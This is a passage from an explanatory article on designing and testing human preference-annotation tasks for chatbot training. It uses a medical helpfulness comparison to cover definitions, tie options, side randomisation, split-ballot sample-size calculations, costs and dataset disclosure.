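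Two rounds of ten think-aloud interviews, with a revision in between, are a reasonable compromise. In *Thinking-aloud methodology applied to health questionnaire development and validation*, Tasson, Bonato and colleagues (2026) examined 84 studies that described their methods fully. The median study had 21 participants and the median session lasted 48 minutes, or about 17 hours of interviewing before any analysis. Half of the studies reported changing, adding or deleting questions afterwards, but this doesn't show that the revisions improved the answers.

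The findings also depend on who conducts the interviews and how they probe. Presser and colleagues describe an experiment in which three organisations tested the same questionnaire, and the problems they found overlapped only modestly. In another, interviewers who probed freely reported more problems than those who probed only when a participant seemed to be struggling, but coders agreed less about whether those problems were real. A developer should therefore check whether each reported problem is real.

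AI companies have used the method for surveys about their products. *Creating benchmarkable components to measure the quality of AI-enhanced developer tools* (2025) describes think-aloud interviews at Google. Nine engineers talked through one set of survey questions, including one about how helpful an AI feature was, and eight engineers talked through another set.

### Moving the definition onto the screen

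The draft explains "helpful" in a PDF. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter recommend putting definitions in the question itself, because survey respondents seldom open links or hover over a word to see its definition. They note that OpenAI used such links or hover text for three questions on the screen that collected data for InstructGPT. In 2024 they knew of no research on whether presenting definitions this way affects labelling.

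The revised screen therefore shows the one-sentence definition directly above the response buttons. The definition has to be short because it may push part of the answers off a small screen. It should also be easy to read, though advice on the reading level varies. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter recommend an eighth-grade level or lower, while Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter, in their 2026 course for the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), recommend tenth grade or lower.

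Adding example pictures to instructions may help annotators more than adding text. In *Labeling instructions matter in biomedical image analysis*, Rädsch, Reinke and colleagues (2022) had 864 annotators outline surgical instruments in images after reading short instructions, longer ones, or longer ones with example pictures. The longer text alone made no significant difference, although professional annotators had expected it to. With pictures, the odds of a severe error were 63% lower than with the short instructions, and most of the improvement came on difficult images.

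The medical task should include a few worked examples of close comparisons, although this extrapolates from outlining objects to judging prose. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter note that annotators sometimes rely too heavily on examples. If the longer answer wins in every example, annotators may learn to choose long answers. The examples should include some where the shorter answer wins, some where the longer answer wins, and at least one tie.

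### Adding a tie and moving the overall choice first

A comparison suits this task because annotators can notice missing steps more easily when the responses are side by side. Five options replace the two buttons: "A much clearer", "A slightly clearer", "About the same", "B slightly clearer" and "B much clearer". Two separate buttons are labelled "I can't judge" and "Neither gives a clear next step". With these options, near-ties aren't recorded as wins, and responses of equal quality can be distinguished from those the annotator couldn't judge.

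If ties are allowed, a developer gets fewer comparisons with a winner for the same money. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of chatbots that use personal memories, offered a similar five-point scale, and 148 of the 821 judgments it kept (18 percent) were ties. At that rate, a developer who wants 10,000 comparisons with a winner has to buy about 12,200, although a training formula that includes ties can use the others too.

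The developer also has to decide what to do with the "neither" answers. For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), three to five people judged each pair, and the researchers removed every pair that at least one person had marked "Neither response is valid". That makes sense when the goal is a set of clean comparisons, but in a medical project the removed pairs would be worth studying separately, because they may show which questions both models handle badly.

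The overall choice now comes before the detailed scores so that scoring can't influence it, although the choice may influence the scores. If the scores are only for diagnosis, the developer can save money by requesting them for a random fifth of the items.

### Sides, reading and session length

The software now puts the new model's answer on the left in a randomly chosen half of trials, so that annotators' preference for one side doesn't help either model. This takes almost no work beyond the programming.

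The one direct test with people judging chatbot answers found no preference for either side. De Langis, Walker and colleagues (*Tracing How Annotators Think*, 2025) asked 300 people to choose the more helpful response in each of ten pairs, with the sides randomised. With about 2,900 usable judgments, the margin of error is about two percentage points, so the study rules out a large average preference for one side but not one as small as the order effect in telephone surveys. The study also blurred the text until people moved the mouse over it, which may have made them read both sides more evenly than usual.

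The mouse movements also showed that people skipped more words towards the ends of responses, and more in the response they rejected than in the one they chose. A medical answer often ends with its warnings, so an annotator might reject it before reaching the most important sentence. De Langis and colleagues suggest adding comprehension questions about the later part of each response. These questions take time and may direct attention to whatever they mention, so the developer could ask them on a few practice items instead of every pair.

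Each annotator will judge 50 pairs. At three minutes per pair, this takes two and a half hours, which the developer divides into five half-hour sessions. In text classification experiments, annotators became slightly less likely to apply a label as they went on, but those experiments don't show how long a session of chatbot comparisons should be. Shorter sessions should limit fatigue but also lead more people to drop out between them. Each annotator also sees the pairs in a different random order, so that no pair always comes last.

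### Repeating items and recording what each annotator saw

Each annotator sees four of the pairs again in a later session, two of them with the sides swapped. This adds 8 percent to the labeling cost. Four repeats are too few to measure any one annotator's consistency well, but 216 annotators provide 864 repeated judgments, enough to estimate overall consistency to within about three percentage points.

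Few projects check whether annotators give the same label twice. Harvey and colleagues cite a search of more than 80,000 papers on language technology, of which only 56 reported this. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, which did, ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and favoured the same response in 68 percent of them. They did so in 73.9 percent of the comparisons where they had first called one response "much better" and 58.6 percent of the 29 where they had called it "slightly better". Someone who chose a tie 18 percent of the time and otherwise picked a side at random the second time would match about 41 percent. The slight preferences were therefore probably not pure guesses, but 29 comparisons are too few to be sure.

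For every judgment, the developer stores:

- a code for the annotator
- the pair and the side on which each answer appeared
- the version of the question and instructions
- the item's place in the session
- the times at which the answers appeared and the annotator responded
- the screen size
- the original response, before anyone converts it into a win or loss

Survey researchers use the term paradata for information about how a task was completed, such as timing, screen size and mouse movements. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter say paradata may help identify careless work, but warn that collecting it raises privacy concerns. Recording timing and screen size is probably justified here, but recording every mouse movement may not be.

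### Finding out why annotators disagree

Next, the developer runs a pilot with a few dozen annotators. They should not respond to every disagreement by removing annotators. Harvey and colleagues distinguish five sources of annotation problems, which need different remedies.

| Source | How it could arise in the medical task | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Error | An annotator ignores the definition | Feedback or more training |
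| Ambiguity | The definition doesn't say whether "ask a pharmacist" is a next step | Rewrite the definition |
| Impossibility | The patient never says which tablets she takes | Remove the item or add the information |
| Subjectivity | One annotator wants a single instruction and another wants the reasons | Narrow the definition, or keep both views |
| Identity | Someone uses a chatbot to produce what should be a human judgment | Screen the annotators |

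Harvey and colleagues suggest repeating items to help tell ambiguity from subjectivity. An annotator who misreads an item the same way each time will pass this check, so the developer should also ask annotators to explain a few of their choices. A button for flagging items that nobody could judge helps the developer find them.

### Comparing two wordings in a split-ballot experiment

After the pilot, the developer has two candidate questions. Version 1 is "Which response is more helpful?", with the definition shown underneath. Version 2 is "Which response would leave a patient with a clearer idea of what to do next?" The developer decides in advance to compare the share of judgments that favour the new model under each version, counting each tie as half a win. The calculation below treats every judgment as a win or a loss, so it slightly overstates the sample size needed if some are ties.

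Suppose the developer wants to detect a shift from 50 to 55 percent. The number of independent judgments needed for each version is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The value 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5 percent, and 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real shift of this size. With p₁ = 0.50 and p₂ = 0.55, the answer is about 1,560.

Judgments by the same person are not independent, however. An annotator who likes long answers will favour the more talkative model again and again. The usual correction is to multiply n by the design effect:

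design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

In this formula, m is the number of judgments per annotator and ρ is the correlation between judgments by the same annotator. If each annotator judges 50 pairs and ρ is 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.05 = 3.45. The developer then needs about 5,400 judgments from 108 annotators for each version, or 10,800 judgments from 216 annotators in total.

| Pairs per annotator | Design effect | Annotators per version | Judgments per version |
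|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.45 | 227 | 2,270 |
| 20 | 1.95 | 153 | 3,060 |
| 50 | 3.45 | 108 | 5,400 |
| 100 | 5.95 | 93 | 9,300 |

Doubling each person's work from 50 to 100 pairs saves only 15 annotators per version and adds 3,900 judgments. However many pairs each person judges, the test needs at least 78 people per version (1,560 × 0.05). Recruiting more people to judge fewer pairs each is usually cheaper, unless training them is expensive.

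The pilot should check the assumption that ρ is 0.05. This value means that annotators' individual rates of choosing the new model have a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points. If the standard deviation were 20 points, ρ would be 0.16 and each version would need 276 annotators judging 50 pairs each.

The software must assign each annotator, rather than each judgment, to one version. The simplest sound analysis is to calculate the share of each annotator's choices that favored the new model, then compare these shares between the two groups of 108 annotators. Treating all 10,800 judgments as independent would produce far too many false positives.

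### Using the same pairs in both versions

Both groups should judge the same pairs, say 540 of them, with ten judgments per pair in each version, so that neither group happens to receive more questions that suit the new model. If the new model's share of wins varies from pair to pair with a standard deviation of 25 points, its average share in two different random sets of 540 pairs would typically differ by about 1.5 points, even with identical wording.

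It also lets the developer see where the wording matters. The developer can't learn much about a single pair from ten judgments, but could compare questions about drugs with questions about symptoms. A new wording might raise the new model's share in one group and lower it in the other, leaving its overall share unchanged.

In a cheaper design, every annotator uses both versions, judging 25 pairs under one wording and 25 different pairs under the other. Each person's lasting tastes largely cancel out, so the developer needs far fewer annotators. But someone who has applied the longer wording to 25 pairs may carry its meaning over to the shorter one, so this design is safer for testing a layout change than a definition.

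### What a difference can and cannot settle

If the new model wins 50 percent of judgments under version 1 and 55 percent under version 2, the wording matters, but the result doesn't show which version is better. Finding no significant difference wouldn't prove that the versions are equivalent, either. With 5,400 judgments each, the margin of error for the difference is about 3.5 points, so the test could easily miss a shift of two points.

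To choose between the versions, the developer needs evidence from outside both questions, and the definition suggests a test. The developer gives each response from 100 of the pairs to new readers, who say what they would do next, and pharmacists mark whether that matches the advice in the response. The better version is the one that led annotators to choose the response readers understood more often. The developer can also use these results to test reward models trained on each version's labels.

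This works only because the developer chose a definition with observable consequences.

### Fixing, randomising or modelling a known effect

A developer who finds an instrument effect in testing can keep one design and document it, split the annotation work among several designs, or estimate the effect and adjust for it.

Developers should use one version of a task throughout when that version fits the definition better than the alternatives, or when results have to be comparable over time. Both reasons apply to the medical question, so the developer should keep its wording the same. The wording will still affect every label, but users of the data will at least know which question the annotators answered.

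Randomising between designs is right when they measure the same thing and there is no reason to think one is more correct, as with the side on which an answer appears or the order of the pairs. It might also be right for two screen layouts. It is wrong for wordings that mean different things, because the pooled labels would match neither question.

Modelling requires the developer to vary the design and record which version each annotator saw. For position, the model needs only one extra number. A change of wording is harder, because it favours some kinds of answer rather than one side of the screen. The reward model then needs a second score, u, for how much each response gains from the change of wording:

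P(A chosen) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[(r_A − r_B) + v × (u_A − u_B)]))

The value of v is ½ for the first wording and −½ for the second. Suppose the learned gap between two responses is 1.0 under the first wording and 0.4 under the second. Then r_A − r_B is 0.7 and u_A − u_B is 0.6. Modelling the effect keeps the answers to both wordings in one dataset, which is useful if different products need different criteria. But the developer must still decide which value of v to use when training the chatbot, and learning a second score takes much more data than learning one number for position.

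### Which advice has been tested on annotation

The AAPOR course lists several "tested principles", but most of the tests were done in surveys rather than annotation tasks. The next table separates the two kinds of evidence for the main choices in the medical task.

| Advice | Evidence from annotation | Evidence from surveys |
|---|---|---|
| Give each label its own question | Changed hate speech labels and the models trained on them | People endorse more entries when they must answer each one |
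| Randomise the order of items | Labels shifted with earlier tweets and with time | Order effects are common for related questions |
| Randomise sides | No side preference in one study of chatbot answers | Small to large effects, depending on the format |
| Offer a tie | Ties can help training if the formula represents them | Many more people give neutral answers |
| Include worked examples | Fewer severe errors in outlining images | Examples remind people of what to include |
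| Show definitions on screen | No research known to Eckman, Plank and Kreuter in 2024 | People seldom open links to definitions |
| Ask one thing at a time | Suggestive cases, but no direct comparison | Standard advice |
| Interview people before launch | Used for surveys about AI tools, without a measured effect on labels | Reveals real problems, but not reliably |

The rows with little evidence from annotation are mostly about comprehension. Annotators who judge hundreds of items might work out what a vague question means, or they might keep misreading it the same way. A developer could find out with little effort by showing a random half of the annotators the definition on screen and giving the other half a link to it.

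### Is the testing worth its cost?

The full experiment would cost about $7,600 before platform fees, assuming three minutes per comparison and the $14 an hour that *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* paid participants. That is about 1.5 percent of the $500,000 that Lambert gives for a smaller preference-data contract. If the annotators were doctors earning $120 an hour, the cost would be about $65,000, or 13 percent, which is much harder to justify when the money could buy more labels instead.

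The developer would spend much of this money anyway if it runs the experiment as the first batch of the real project and keeps the 5,400 labels from the version it chooses. A developer who only cares about large shifts can run a smaller test. Detecting a difference between 50 and 60 percent takes about 1,350 judgments from 27 annotators per version, a quarter of the original number.

AI models might make early screening cheaper still. In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 imitate 1,271 residents of the Baltimore area and predict their answers to 22 survey questions that no one had yet asked. The predictions ranked the questions well by average answer (a correlation of 0.71) but poorly by how much people's answers varied (0.31). A developer could use a simulation like this to spot questions whose answers would bunch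 at one end of the scale. It is less suited to choosing between wordings, because the study didn't test that and because models have reacted differently from people to the same change in a labelling task.

Better annotators may matter more than better questions. In the experiment by Rädsch and colleagues, professional annotators' odds of a severe error were 0.09 times those of crowdworkers, a bigger difference than the example pictures made. In the driving game, training changed people's choices more than wording did. A developer with a small budget should probably spend it first on suitable people, a handful of interviews and a practice test. But skilled annotators who are given a flawed definition will still apply it, perhaps more consistently than others would.

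A project with only 2,000 labels is too small to justify a large split-ballot experiment. Randomising sides and item order, repeating a few items and storing full records are worthwhile at any scale, because they add little work and nobody can reconstruct a missing record later.

### What a dataset report should disclose

Eckman, Plank and Kreuter call for developers to publish the instructions, the wording of the questions and information about the annotators. Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter add screenshots and the rules for selecting annotators. Harvey and colleagues found that most of their interviewees looked through a sample of labels to see whether they seemed right, but didn't document the results, and recommend reporting these checks as well. For the medical task, a full report would include:

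- the exact question, definition and response options, with screenshots
- the complete instructions, including examples and test items
- how the developer recruited, screened, trained and paid the annotators, and what medical knowledge they had
- whether pharmacists, doctors or survey researchers helped to design the task
- how the software assigned sides, item order and question versions, and the date of every change
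- the number of annotators per pair, pairs per person and length of sessions
- the results of interviews, pilots and experiments, including the versions the developer rejected
- how often annotators gave the same answer to repeated items, and what informal checks found
- every rule for excluding labels or people, and how many each rule removed
- how the developer combined answers and treated ties, "can't judge" and "neither"
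- the individual answers and the position of each response, as far as privacy allows

Exclusion rules can change how much annotators appear to agree. HelpSteer3-Preference, like HelpSteer2-Preference, kept only the three most similar annotations for each pair, so the remaining labels overstate how much annotators agreed. Readers can allow for this because the researchers published the rule.

Eckman, Plank and Kreuter cite an analysis in which polling firms that had joined AAPOR's Transparency Initiative, and so agreed to disclose their methods, outperformed other pollsters. Careful firms may be more willing to join, so this doesn't show that disclosure made them more accurate. Asking for disclosure also doesn't guarantee it. Rädsch and colleagues checked two years of competitions registered with a leading medical imaging society and found that 76 percent had not provided any labelling instructions,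 although the society's reporting guideline explicitly asks for them.
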